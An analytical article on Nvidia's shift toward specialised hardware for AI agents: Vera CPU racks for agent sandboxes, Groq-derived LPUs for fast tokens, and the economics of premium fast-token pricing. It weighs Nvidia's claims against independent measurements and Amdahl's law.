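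Labs also need sandboxes to train agents. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. For a coding task, the program usually scores an attempt by running tests. Attempts change files, so each one needs its own copy of the environment. If a lab has the model try 500 tasks 16 times each, it needs 8,000 sandboxes, preferably all at once.

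*DeepSeek Elastic Compute*, which describes the Chinese lab DeepSeek's sandbox platform, identifies these attempts and model evaluation as the platform's heaviest load. *RollArt* (2025) recommends running the environments on separate CPU clusters while GPUs handle the model. It also reports that a training step took 366 seconds on average when everything worked, but 513 seconds when some environments failed.

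### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a task. If a part that takes a share $p$ of the time becomes $s$ times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose the model takes 60% of an agent's time and the tools take 40%. Making the model ten times faster cuts its part to 6% of the original time, but the tools still take 40%. The whole task then takes 46% of the original time, so it is only about 2.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast model would make it only 2.5 times faster.

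The table shows the result for three shares of tool time. The faster CPU runs tools 1.8 times as fast, which is the speedup Nvidia claims for Vera.

| Share of time in tools | Model 10 times faster | CPU 1.8 times faster | Both | Gain from the CPU once the model is faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3× | 1.05× | 6.9× | 1.3× |
| 40% | 2.2× | 1.2× | 3.5× | 1.6× |
| 60% | 1.6× | 1.4× | 2.7× | 1.7× |

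When the model is slow, a faster CPU hardly matters unless tools take up much of the time. If the model becomes ten times faster, tools that took 40% of the time now take 87%, and the CPU becomes the obvious thing to improve. Nvidia therefore has more reason to sell fast CPUs if customers buy LPUs. But the table assumes that a faster CPU speeds up everything the tools do, which is far from true.

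### How much time and energy the tools take

Estimates of how much of an agent's time goes to running tools range from 2% to 90%. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran Claude Code with two open models of about 30 billion parameters on a pair of H100 GPUs. Tools took 2–29% of the time, with the highest shares on tasks that needed web searches, and the model took the rest. *AgentLens* (2026), a comparison of software frameworks for building agents, reports that tools take 22–43% of the time and use the CPU in short bursts.

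In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, tools took 60% of the time between a request and its answer. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. In five of them, tools and other components outside the language model took about as much time as the model, or more. An agent that operates a desktop spent over 70% of its time in the desktop sandbox, and one that does machine learning research spent 90% running experiments.

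The speed of the GPU explains some of the spread. Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, ran the same coding agent on two systems. With a workstation GPU, running code took 25% of the time on one set of tasks and 38% on another. With an H200, a much faster GPU for generating text, the share rose to as much as 65%. This is what Amdahl's law predicts, although the two systems also had different CPUs. (Two of the five researchers work for Intel, which benefits if CPUs matter more.)

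Studies also count very different things as tool time. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the median request spent only 0.3 seconds in tools, while calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of the time. Almost 90% of the execution time that Codex recorded came from a tool it uses mainly to wait for commands already running. Other calls included the time a person took to approve a command or answer a question. The research agent's sandboxes contained GPUs, so much of its 90% share wasn't CPU work. The tools' share of the time is therefore an upper limit on what a better CPU could improve.

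Raj and colleagues also measured energy on a system with an H200 and Nvidia's earlier Grace CPU. The CPU used 61% of the energy above idle when the agent searched a very large collection of documents. For the coding agent, it used 10–16% with up to eight tasks at once and 33% with 128. These figures leave out idle power, which was about 140 watts for each chip, so a CPU still uses a fair amount of electricity while it waits for the model.

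### Fewer cores, but faster ones

Huang told Stratechery in March 2026 that CPU makers had spent a decade designing for cloud companies, which rent out processors by the core. More cores meant more to rent, so core count came before the speed of each core, and some chips now have several hundred cores. But a script or a compiler often runs its steps one after another and can't use many cores at once. When a GPU is waiting for the result, Huang said, "you want the fastest single-threaded computer you can possibly get".

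Vera has 88 Olympus cores, which Nvidia designed itself. They use the instruction set of the British company Arm, whereas Intel's and AMD's server chips use an older one called x86. Each core can run two threads at once. The chip supports up to 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory common in phones and laptops, with a bandwidth of up to 1.2 terabytes per second.

NVIDIA says this is three times as much bandwidth per core as leading x86 chips have. Comparing bandwidth per core favours Vera, because it has fewer cores to share the bandwidth. Still, each core gets nearly 14 gigabytes per second, which should help when all of them are working.

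When Vera serves as the host processor for GPUs, it connects to them through a link called NVLink-C2C at 1.8 terabytes per second, about seven times the speed of the PCIe connection Nvidia had planned for Rubin CPX. The faster link lets the system move idle KV caches to CPU memory and back more quickly. An NVL72 rack has 36 Vera CPUs for its 72 GPUs.

Huang argued that a CPU without enough bandwidth would hold back many GPUs. This is clearest in training, where the GPUs may have to wait for the slowest sandboxes. In a service with many users, a GPU can generate tokens for other agents while one agent runs its tests, so a slow CPU mainly delays that agent's user. The wait still takes up some GPU capacity, because the agent's cache stays in GPU memory unless the software moves it elsewhere.

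### The rack of 256 CPUs

The standalone rack holds 256 Vera CPUs with 22,528 cores and up to 400 terabytes of memory, though NVIDIA recommends 200 terabytes. At 250 to 450 watts each, the CPUs alone draw between 64 and 115 kilowatts, so the rack needs liquid cooling. It connects to the GPU racks over Ethernet rather than NVLink-C2C. Ethernet should be fast enough for most agents, since Chang and colleagues found that a session moves tens of megabytes at most.

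Nvidia says the rack can run more than 22,500 environments at once, or one per core. Operators often put more than one environment on each core. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), sandboxes are well suited to sharing CPUs because they use so little CPU while they wait for the model. *TideSand* (2026) reports that Modal, a commercial sandbox provider, lets customers use spare CPU capacity beyond what they have reserved, and that its competitor E2B allocates memory only when a sandbox needs it.

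Memory would also allow much more sharing. The 200 terabytes give each of the 22,500 environments nearly 9 gigabytes. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a typical sandbox peaked at 0.8 gigabytes, although one reached 28 gigabytes while compiling and testing code.

Reserving cores makes run times more predictable. Adiletta and colleagues cite a test in which eight sandboxes ran 1.22 times slower when they shared 128 cores than when each had 16 to itself. If a program has to finish within a time limit during training, other sandboxes sharing its cores could slow it enough that a correct answer counts as a failure.

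The number of CPU racks a data centre needs depends partly on how many tokens each agent keeps in GPU memory. With the 31-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections, a Rubin GPU has memory for about 310 agents with 8,192 tokens each. A rack of 72 GPUs could then serve about 22,300 agents, almost exactly the number of cores in a CPU rack. With 100,000 tokens each, which is closer to what coding agents use, the GPU rack has room for only 1,800 agents. One CPU rack would then be enough for 12 GPU racks if each agent had its own core, and for more if agents shared cores. Training could need many more CPUs per GPU.

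### Nvidia's claims and the tests

At the launch, NVIDIA (2026) said Vera was 50% faster than traditional CPUs and twice as efficient. In May, when the chip was in full production, NVIDIA (2026) said Vera completed tasks 1.8 times as fast as x86 processors. Both figures are Nvidia's own, and the company may have changed the tasks or the competing chip between the two comparisons.

*Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* (Coutand, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, gives two more comparisons for a data centre with 100 megawatts of power. Vera runs 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest x86 chip, and runs each agent twice as fast as the most energy-efficient one. Each figure compares Vera with the rival that is weaker on that measure. The post says Vera is also faster than the fastest x86 chip but doesn't say by how much. It also shows that x86 makers already sell both fast chips and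 chips with many cores, so Huang's contrast with cloud CPUs describes only part of the market.

Coutand also summarises tests by companies that Nvidia calls partners:

- Perplexity, an AI search company, ran coding tasks 1.5 times as fast as on traditional CPUs.
- DeepInfra, which runs models for customers, measured up to 2.2 times the speed of the best x86 chip when coordinating agents.
- DuckLabs, which develops a database, measured about 1.5 times the median performance of an Intel Xeon 6 system.
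- Modal ran up to twice as many sandboxes per core as on comparable x86 hardware.
- Daytona, another sandbox provider, started 1,000 sandboxes in 10.8 seconds, against 88.4 on x86.

These tests used realistic work, so they are more useful than a specification sheet. But Nvidia chose which results to list, and some of the companies plan to use the chip. Modal's figure is per core, so a rival chip with 200 cores, each half as fast, would do slightly more total work than Vera with its 88. The eightfold lead Daytona reported is too large to come from faster cores alone and probably reflects other differences between the systems.

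Adiletta and colleagues at Brown University tested the reasoning behind Vera, though on an Intel desktop processor rather than Vera itself. They recorded a model's responses on 39 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, then replayed them so that every run used the same commands. This let them change one feature of the processor at a time.

Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz, a factor of 2.2, made the CPU's part of a typical task only 1.15 times faster for a single agent and 1.34 times faster with eight agents. By Amdahl's law, about a quarter of the CPU's part depended on clock speed with one agent, and just under half with eight. The rest probably includes waiting for disks, downloads and timers. Going from one core to four sped up a single agent by less than 5%.

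The results support Huang's view that an agent needs fast cores more than many cores, but the benefit is much smaller than Nvidia's figures suggest. Suppose again that tools take 40% of the time and the model becomes ten times faster. If only a quarter of the tool time depends on the CPU, a CPU 1.8 times as fast makes the whole task a further 11% faster, not 63% as in the table above. If half of the tool time depends on the CPU, the gain is 24%.

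Doubling the speed of the memory changed the time by only about 1%, although Nvidia promotes Vera for its memory bandwidth. That test ran a single agent, whereas a full Vera has at least 88 competing for memory. With eight agents running, speeding up the cache and connections that the cores share made tasks about 10% faster, so Vera's bandwidth could matter more under full load. Database searches should also benefit from the bandwidth, because they read far more data than most coding tasks.

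AMD has criticised Nvidia, and to a lesser extent Arm, for claiming to have designed a CPU for agents, according to *Nvidia says it’s ‘absurd’ to assume that company predicted the agentic moment* (Roach, 2026). Nvidia's head of CPUs replied that the company had relied on basic principles and "product intuition", and that it would be absurd to think it had foreseen the rise of agents. AMD is right about the marketing, since Nvidia's launch announcement called Vera "Purpose-Built for Agentic AI". Vera's fast cores are useful to agents whatever its designers had in mind, but that also means AMD, Intel and Arm can compete for the same work with their own general-purpose chips.

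### Sales so far

Nvidia sold CPUs without GPUs before Vera. By May 2026 it had shipped nearly 2.5 million Grace CPUs, most of them presumably as hosts for GPUs. In July, Nvidia's Ian Buck said it had shipped standalone Grace servers "in the hundreds of thousands", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'*. Meta had agreed in February to use such servers.

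At the launch Nvidia named Alibaba, ByteDance, Meta and Oracle among the companies planning to use Vera, along with CoreWeave and other firms that rent out AI computers. Buck later hand-delivered the first systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceXAI, and in August to Amazon's cloud division. These deliveries show interest but don't indicate how many chips the companies will buy. Oracle plans to install hundreds of thousands of Vera CPUs, starting in 2026, according to Rallies' *Nvidia Begins Vera CPU Shipments as Oracle Plans Hundreds of Thousands*.

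In spring 2026, Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress forecast nearly $20 billion in "total CPU revenue" for the year, in a market she put at $200 billion a year. Wccftech's *NVIDIA To Become The Worlds Leading CPU Supplier* says the $20 billion covers only standalone CPUs, but Kress doesn't say that in the remarks it quotes. The difference is large because every NVL72 rack contains 36 Vera CPUs, which Nvidia would sell even if nobody bought the CPUs on their own. If the total includes them, it is a poor measure of demand for standalone CPUs.

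Nvidia is also looking for customers outside AI. In November it announced a Vera rack for scientific computing, due in early 2027. Germany's climate computing centre has chosen Vera for its next supercomputer, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Takes Aim at x86 in Scientific Computing* (2026). In Nvidia's own test with OpenFOAM, a program that simulates the flow of air and liquids, Vera did 2.4 times as much work per watt as existing systems.

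### Why Nvidia also works with Intel

Nvidia competes with Intel in server chips but is also working with it on x86 processors that connect to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink, mainly because programs compiled for x86 don't run directly on Arm chips such as Vera. A cloud company can recompile its own code, but a bank may depend on old programs that exist only for x86. Huang told Stratechery that many businesses have software they don't want to move, and that Nvidia's own PCs and workstations still used x86.

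In the first half of 2027, computer makers plan to sell standard business servers that combine Vera with Nvidia GPUs. The head of Advizex, a reseller that installs Nvidia systems, expects the same reluctance from some customers (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers*). He said many are new to Arm and keep to their existing standards until they are ready to adopt another that has proved itself.

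An ordinary x86 processor connects to GPUs through PCIe, so customers who stay with x86 give up NVLink, the faster link between CPU and GPU. An Intel x86 chip with NVLink would remove that tradeoff. It could also suit agents that operate desktop applications, many of which exist only for x86. Nvidia would not sell these customers a Vera CPU, but it could still sell them GPUs, which bring in far more money.

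## Charging more for faster tokens

LPUs use a lot of power to produce relatively few tokens, so a provider that buys them has to charge more per token. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told Patel in April 2026 that Nvidia bought Groq's technology because the market had changed. He said tokens were free or very cheap a couple of years earlier, and higher throughput was always better, but some customers now made so much money with AI that they would pay extra for a quicker answer from the same model. He gave the example of Nvidia's own software engineers, who would get more done if their coding agents responded faster.

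Sellers have long offered one product in several versions at different prices. A courier, for example, charges more to deliver a parcel tomorrow than next week, and customers in a hurry choose the faster service. With a single price, the courier would either lose the patient customers or charge the hurried ones less than they are willing to pay. Fast tokens, like express parcels, also cost more to provide, because a chip that generates tokens quickly for each user can serve fewer users at once. The higher price has to make up for that before it adds to profit.

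### Huang's price tiers

In the March keynote, Huang said that tokens are a commodity and that their market will split into tiers as it matures (NVIDIA, 2026). He described a free tier and four paid ones, with example prices of $3, $6, $45 and $150 per million tokens. He introduced the $150 tier with "maybe one day".

The higher tiers offer larger models and longer contexts as well as faster tokens, so the fiftyfold price range from $3 to $150 overstates what customers might pay for speed alone. Huang's narrower claim in the April interview concerned a single model sold at several response times.

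Huang defended the top price with the example of a researcher who uses 50 million tokens a day. At $150 per million, that is $7,500 a day, or about $1.9 million over 250 working days. He thought a research team would hardly notice the cost. But it is several times the "several hundred thousand dollars a year" he told Stratechery that companies pay an engineer. Most customers would probably buy such tokens only for their most urgent work.

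Huang then divided the power of a one-gigawatt data centre equally between four tiers. On this calculation, which he called simplistic, Blackwell would generate five times as much revenue as Hopper, and Vera Rubin five times as much as Blackwell. The calculation keeps prices fixed while the supply of tokens grows enormously, so real revenue would probably rise much less.

His advice on LPX was more cautious. He said an operator that mostly needs high throughput should buy only Vera Rubin, while one with a lot of coding and other valuable engineering work should add Groq's chips to "maybe 25%" of the data centre. That quarter would presumably still contain Rubin GPUs, because the LPUs need them for large models.

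### When a fast service pays

Suppose a data centre has a fixed amount of power and can sell every token it produces. Each megawatt produces $T$ ordinary tokens per hour, which sell at a price $p_0$. The fast service keeps only a fraction $f$ of that throughput and sells its tokens at $p_1$. Moving one megawatt to the fast service gives up $p_0 T$ of revenue per hour and brings in $p_1 f T$, so the move pays if

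$$p_1 f > p_0 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{p_1}{p_0} > \frac{1}{f}$$

If the fast service keeps a fifth of the throughput, it has to charge more than five times as much per token to earn more than the ordinary service. As an illustration, a megawatt might produce 1.8 billion ordinary tokens per hour, which would bring in $1,800 at $1 per million. The fast service would produce 360 million tokens and have to charge $5 per million to earn the same.

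The owner also has to pay for the extra hardware. If this costs $\Delta c$ per megawatt per hour, the condition becomes

$$p_1 > \frac{p_0 + \Delta c / T}{f}$$

An extra $360 per hour adds 20 cents for every million ordinary tokens given up, which raises the break-even price from $5 to $6. The $360 is also illustrative, but plausible. Huang told Stratechery that a gigawatt data centre costs $50–60 billion, of which $15–17 billion is for land, power and the building. The equipment therefore costs about $40 million per megawatt. If it lasts four years, an extra $360 per hour adds about a third to that cost.

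The assumption that every token sells matters even more. The table shows revenue when an operator moves a quarter of its power to a fast service that produces a fifth as many tokens from the same power, as a percentage of what the data centre would earn from ordinary tokens alone. The figures exclude the extra hardware cost and count unused fast capacity as earning nothing.

| Fast price divided by ordinary price | Revenue if all fast tokens sell | Revenue if half of them sell |
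|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 88% |
| 10 | 125% | 100% |
| 20 | 175% | 125% |

Even at ten times the ordinary price, the operator gains nothing if half the fast capacity is idle. An operator that runs its fast service on GPUs can move them to ordinary work when demand for fast tokens is low. LPUs are much less useful for ordinary work, because GPUs are better at producing cheap tokens in bulk.

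Huang acknowledged this risk. He told Stratechery that buying LPX is "not worth it" for a provider without business customers, where perhaps two-thirds of users pay nothing, because it would add a lot of expense and take power away from the free service.

Although free tokens have a price of zero, $p_0$ has to include what free users are worth to a provider, because some of them later start paying. Setting $p_0$ to zero would make the formula wrongly imply that selling fast tokens at any price is an improvement. A provider like this would also have few customers for fast tokens, which puts it in the right-hand column of the table. Huang thought LPX suited businesses like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which earn a lot from coding agents. Nvidia was less careful in its launch announcement, where it promised more revenue "for all AI providers".

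### What fast tokens cost in 2026

Anthropic had already launched a fast mode for its Claude Opus 4.6 model on 7 February, five weeks before the keynote. It was 2.5 times as fast as the standard service. According to Willison (2026), in *Claude*, it cost six times as much, with output tokens at $150 per million instead of $25.

The premium soon fell. Anthropic charges $50 for fast-mode output from a later model, Opus 4.8. That is twice the standard price, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. OpenAI also charges double. Fast output from GPT-5.6 Sol cost $40 in August, according to *Fast mode for API Customers*, while Willison (2026) gives a standard price of $20 in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

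| Fast service | Output price per million tokens | Multiple of standard price | Multiple of standard speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $150 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $40 | 2 | up to 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $100 | 2 | 1.8 |

These speeds are the developers' own figures, except those for GPT-6 Astra, which Vercel, a company that passes its customers' requests on to many AI models, measured on live traffic. The median was 47 tokens per second in Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* and 84 in its *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*. The fast version's first token also arrived sooner, after 1.1 seconds instead of 3.4.

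OpenAI also offers two slower services, Batch and Flex, at half the standard price, according to *GPT-6 Astra*. A million output tokens from the same model therefore cost $25, $50 or $100, depending on how long the customer will wait. Huang described this segmentation in his keynote, but with a much wider range of prices.

At twice the price, a fast service earns more per GPU than the ordinary service if it keeps more than half of the ordinary throughput. GPUs can do this at moderate speeds. In the first section's example of a 31-billion-parameter model on one Rubin GPU, reducing the batch from 128 users to 32 raises each user's speed from 160 to 385 tokens per second and keeps 59% of the throughput. At twice the price, the GPU would earn about 19% more. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes the service as the same model with "a faster inference configuration". That would fit smaller batches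 on the same chips, but the page doesn't identify the hardware.

These services therefore support Huang's view that some customers will pay for speed, but they don't show that providers need LPUs to deliver it. The case for a different chip starts at speeds where GPU throughput falls sharply. On the Blackwell rack that SemiAnalysis tested, going from 125 to 250 tokens per second made each token 22 times as expensive, so doubling the price would cover very little of the increase.

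### A fast tier on a different chip

OpenAI announced a service in this range on 13 August in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). The service ran GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times the standard speed, on wafer-sized chips from Nvidia's competitor Cerebras. On Cerebras' blog, Er (2026) says in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that this is five times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which implies about 150 tokens per second for Claude.

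OpenAI had already tried Cerebras' chips with a smaller model. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which generates more than 1,000 tokens per second and was OpenAI's first GPT model to run on non-Nvidia hardware, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. Customers who wanted that speed had to accept a less capable model. With Ultrafast, they no longer have to, so it is a much better test of Huang's idea.

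It is also close to what Nvidia wants LPX to do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Nvidia is aiming for up to 1,500 tokens per second because 100 is reasonable for people but very slow for agents. Nvidia was right that a leading AI developer would use a second kind of chip for fast tokens, but the first large example runs on a competitor's chips.

Ultrafast began as a preview for a few companies, and the announcement gave no price. OpenAI said it would widen access as capacity grew. It has since opened the mode to everyone who uses GPT-6 Astra through its API, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. In November it added subscribers who pay $200, starting with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Those who pay $500 can also use the mode with GPT-6.2 Astra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

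The wider access suggests that early customers found the speed useful and that OpenAI has more capacity for it. It is weak evidence about price, because subscribers pay a fixed fee rather than paying per fast token. The announcements also contain no figures for how many customers use the fast services or how much they spend.

### Who benefits from a faster answer

By a rough calculation, GPT-6 Astra's fast mode costs about $80 for each hour of waiting it saves. Suppose a coding agent sends the model 140,000 tokens, the median in SemiAnalysis' recorded traffic, with all but 1,100 already in the cache, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply. The call costs about 20 cents at the standard rates and 40 cents in fast mode. At the speeds Vercel measured, writing the reply takes 12 seconds in fast mode instead of 21, so the customer pays an extra 20 cents to save about nine seconds.

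Most of the extra cost is for input, because fast mode doubles the price of cached input as well as output, and in this example the cached input costs nearly three times as much as the reply. Users whose agents reread long contexts therefore pay a lot for a modest gain. Anthropic also charges the full uncached price for the whole conversation the first time a user turns on fast mode in it, or $1.40 for 140,000 tokens on Claude Opus 4.8.

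An engineer who earns $300,000 a year costs about $150 per hour, so $80 is a good price if the engineer is waiting for the answer, but a waste of money if the engineer is doing something else. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that Anthropic gave similar advice when it launched its first fast mode, recommending it for live debugging and quick code changes, and the standard mode for long runs in which the agent works alone.

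This weakens Nvidia's argument that agents need far more speed than people do. An agent may write thousands of tokens that nobody reads, but a faster answer is worth paying for only if someone is waiting for the result or it is due by a deadline. That is true of most of the uses OpenAI suggests for Ultrafast, which include finding the cause of an ongoing outage, checking financial transactions for fraud, and answering customers on the phone or in an online shop.

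Time spent running tools limits the benefit further, although the provider still charges for every fast token. If tools take 40% of an agent's time, a model that writes 14 times faster makes the whole task only 2.3 times faster, by Amdahl's law.

Software can hide part of this wait. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 can keep reasoning, call other tools or answer another part of the request while a tool runs. This helps when a task has several independent parts, but not when an agent needs a test result before it can decide what to correct.

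### How long the premium might last

The price of Claude's fast mode fell from six times the standard price to twice the standard price in about half a year, while the advertised gain in speed stayed the same. Anthropic may have found more computing capacity, responded to OpenAI's prices or discovered that few customers would pay six times as much. A provider that bought hardware in February expecting to charge six times the standard price would have been badly wrong by August.

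Capacity for fast tokens is still limited, though it is becoming easier to get. In November, customers could use fast mode on Opus 5.5 without requesting access, for $40 per million output tokens, while the older Opus 5 still had a waiting list. Anthropic sets a separate limit on how much fast output each customer can use, and rejects requests when it runs out of fast capacity.

Ordinary tokens are getting cheaper too. OpenAI at least halved the prices of two models in September and credited better inference and caching (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). If fast and ordinary prices fall by the same proportion, the dollar gap between them shrinks, which makes the extra hardware harder to pay for. In the illustrative example, if competition alone cuts the ordinary price from $1 to $0.50, with no gain in throughput, the break-even price for fast tokens falls from $6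 to $3.50. That is seven times the ordinary price instead of six.

Faster GPUs are a more direct threat to LPX. Huang said in the keynote that Vera Rubin produces ten times as many tokens as Grace Blackwell in the most valuable tier, even without LPUs. A GPU that keeps more of its throughput at high speed benefits providers and their customers by making a fast service profitable at a lower premium. But it also lets providers sell more fast tokens without buying LPX, and the added supply should push prices down.

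LPX therefore needs customers who want more speed than the latest GPUs can deliver. Huang said the 72-GPU rack was hard to beat for most work but "runs out of steam" if a service has to deliver 1,000 tokens per second rather than 400. Providers can use GPUs to serve customers who pay double for about 84 tokens per second, which is well below that range. Demand for services like Ultrafast is a much better guide to how many LPX racks Nvidia can sell.

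## Which reasons explain the change, and what it costs

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the LPU was a response to demand for fast tokens. That demand doesn't explain Rubin CPX, which would mainly have made prompts cheaper to process, and it explains racks of CPUs only indirectly. Nvidia may also have wanted to match the hardware to each part of the work, get around shortages, respond to rivals or sell more of the equipment in a data centre.

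| Explanation | Rubin CPX | Groq 3 LPU | Vera CPU racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the work need different hardware | Good fit | Good fit | Loose fit, since tools have always run on CPUs |
| Customers pay for speed | Poor fit | Best fit, and Huang's own reason | Indirect, since faster models make slow tools matter more |
| The chip avoids scarce supplies | It avoided HBM, but Nvidia dropped it | A real benefit, but probably not the motive | Weak, since the racks need a lot of other memory |
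| Rivals were winning | Poor fit | Plausible, but only inference | Poor fit |
| Nvidia earns more from the whole data centre | Only inference | Only inference | Best fit |

### Why the change came when it did

Prefill and decode have needed different hardware for years. Researchers gave each phase its own GPUs in 2024, and Huang told Stratechery in March 2026 that Nvidia had been thinking about dividing up inference for two or three years. For most of that time Nvidia sold the same GPUs for both phases, so their different hardware needs alone can't explain why it changed when it did.

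Changes in the models may partly explain why Nvidia now sells several kinds of AI chip. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis point out that the leading mixture-of-experts models are becoming sparser, so each token uses a smaller share of the experts. This makes GPUs less efficient at running the experts, the part of a large model that Nvidia assigns to LPUs.

Huang attributed the change to the market. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia might add other accelerators if the workload changed dramatically, meaning the kinds of customers and prices, not the algorithms. But Nvidia started working with Groq around June 2025, about eight months before Anthropic launched a fast mode at six times its standard price. Nvidia could see some demand because Groq and Cerebras were already selling fast tokens, though it was still betting on what a leading AI lab could charge for them.

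OpenAI announced its agreement to use Cerebras' chips in January 2026, after the Groq deal, which suggests that the agreement didn't trigger the deal. Huang told Stratechery that he hadn't known about the agreement and that "it wouldn't have changed anything". The dates are better evidence than his denial, because a chief executive has little reason to admit that he was responding to a competitor. Nvidia may still have been worried about Groq and Cerebras earlier, and the reported talks between OpenAI and Groq would have given it reason to be, but whether it acted on them is a guess.

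Competition explains the other two products, CPX and Vera, even less well. Nvidia was ahead of its rivals with CPX, and SemiAnalysis expected AMD and others to need a similar chip. Vera was Nvidia's entry into a market that Intel and AMD already held.

### Selling more of the data centre

By Huang's figures, at least $33 billion of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre goes to computing, networking and storage, and each new kind of chip lets Nvidia compete for more of that spending.

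Huang told Stratechery that customers benefit too. He said separate suppliers each over-design their own parts because they don't know what the others are doing, while a company that designs the parts together can cut this excess and get more tokens from the same power. He added that customers could still take whichever parts they liked.

This explanation fits Vera best, though CPUs are a small business by Nvidia's standards. Nvidia forecast nearly $20 billion in CPU revenue for the year, less than a fifth of the $107.6 billion it reported for its data centre business in a single quarter. Vera may be worth more to Nvidia for keeping customers' GPUs busy than for its own sales.

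The LPX rack fits less well with the idea that Nvidia mainly wants to supply every part. In the production design that Patel and colleagues described in March, the host processor in each tray is an Intel chip, and the FPGAs that connect the LPUs to the GPUs come from Altera. If supplying every part were the main aim, Nvidia would have used its own CPU. It more likely chose these parts to save time, since it took over a nearly finished system from Groq and wanted to sell it the same year.

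### Avoiding the shortage of GPUs' parts

The supply argument for the LPU starts with the limits on GPU production. A Rubin GPU needs capacity on the 3-nanometre production lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's GPUs. It also needs HBM and the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. A shortage of any of these limits how many GPUs Nvidia can sell.

Dwarkesh Patel cited SemiAnalysis estimates to Huang that AI chips would use 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Nvidia was already the largest customer, so it had little room to grow by taking capacity from other companies.

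The LP30, Nvidia's first LPU, needs none of these things. Samsung makes it on its SF4 process, and it is a single die without HBM or advanced packaging. Nvidia can therefore sell LPUs without making fewer GPUs. Patel and colleagues call this "true incremental revenue" from capacity that nobody else can use. "Nobody else" is an exaggeration, because by their own account Samsung was struggling to find customers for its advanced processes. Another company could have used the capacity too, but it would have needed a chip designed for SF4.

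The extra capacity is also useful only for generating tokens quickly. It takes about 15 LPUs to match the arithmetic of one Rubin GPU and 576 to match its memory, so Samsung's factories can't do much about a general shortage of GPUs.

Power limits the benefit further. When Stratechery asked in March what was holding the industry back, Huang said everything was close to its limit and "you couldn't double anything, really". An operator with no spare power has to leave out some GPUs to power LPX. Nvidia loses nothing if another customer has the power to run those GPUs, but the first operator has fewer ordinary tokens to sell.

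The chip's history suggests that Nvidia did not want the LPU for this reason. Groq chose Samsung before Nvidia was involved, because Samsung offered good terms and invested in Groq. Groq was already planning to move its fourth-generation chip to TSMC.

Nvidia is keeping to that plan. Patel and colleagues report that the LP40 will use TSMC's N3P, a 3-nanometre process, and TSMC's advanced packaging. Stacking DRAM on the chip, as planned, would add memory from SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make HBM. By 2028, LPUs could therefore compete with GPUs for the same suppliers. This suggests that Nvidia did not license Groq's technology mainly to get away from TSMC, since it would then have had good reason to keep the next version at Samsung.

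One possible reply is that Nvidia's newest GPUs may have moved to a more advanced process by then, which would free 3-nanometre capacity for LPUs. Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in chip production lasts longer than two or three years, and that people had stopped talking about the shortage of advanced packaging after TSMC doubled its capacity several times.

In the same interview, Patel asked whether Nvidia would ever use spare 7-nanometre capacity to make an improved version of an old GPU. Huang said this would take research and development that "no one could afford", because each generation changes the packaging, the number formats and the whole system as well as the transistors. He said he would do it "in a heartbeat", but only if capacity were never going to grow again.

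This objection doesn't apply to the LP30, because Groq had already designed it for Samsung's process and Nvidia didn't have to pay for a redesign. But Huang's answer shows he didn't think a shortage at TSMC alone justified developing a different chip.

CPX is evidence against the supply explanation too. It used GDDR7 instead of HBM, so it should have become more attractive as HBM grew scarcer in 2026, yet Nvidia dropped it that spring. GDDR7 may also have been hard to get, but Nvidia hasn't confirmed that. Nvidia has responded to shortages mainly by booking supplies early. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

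### The case that Nvidia hasn't changed course

Huang denied that Nvidia had changed its strategy, and he had a better case than his critics sometimes admit. He called Nvidia an accelerated computing company, not a GPU company. On this view, Nvidia has always found work that general-purpose processors do badly and moved it to hardware that does it better. Most of that work went to GPUs because one programmable chip suited most of it. Some went to Mellanox's network equipment, and some now goes to LPUs.

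He also told Patel that Nvidia had the money and the engineers to develop several architectures at once, but didn't because its simulations showed that the alternatives were provably worse. He said this in April 2026, four months after the Groq deal, and in the same answer described Groq as an addition for one new part of the market. Apart from that, he said, "if I had more money, I would put more behind Nvidia's architecture".

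By this account, Nvidia's rule both before and after the deal was to put nearly everything into the best architecture and add another only for a job the first couldn't do well.

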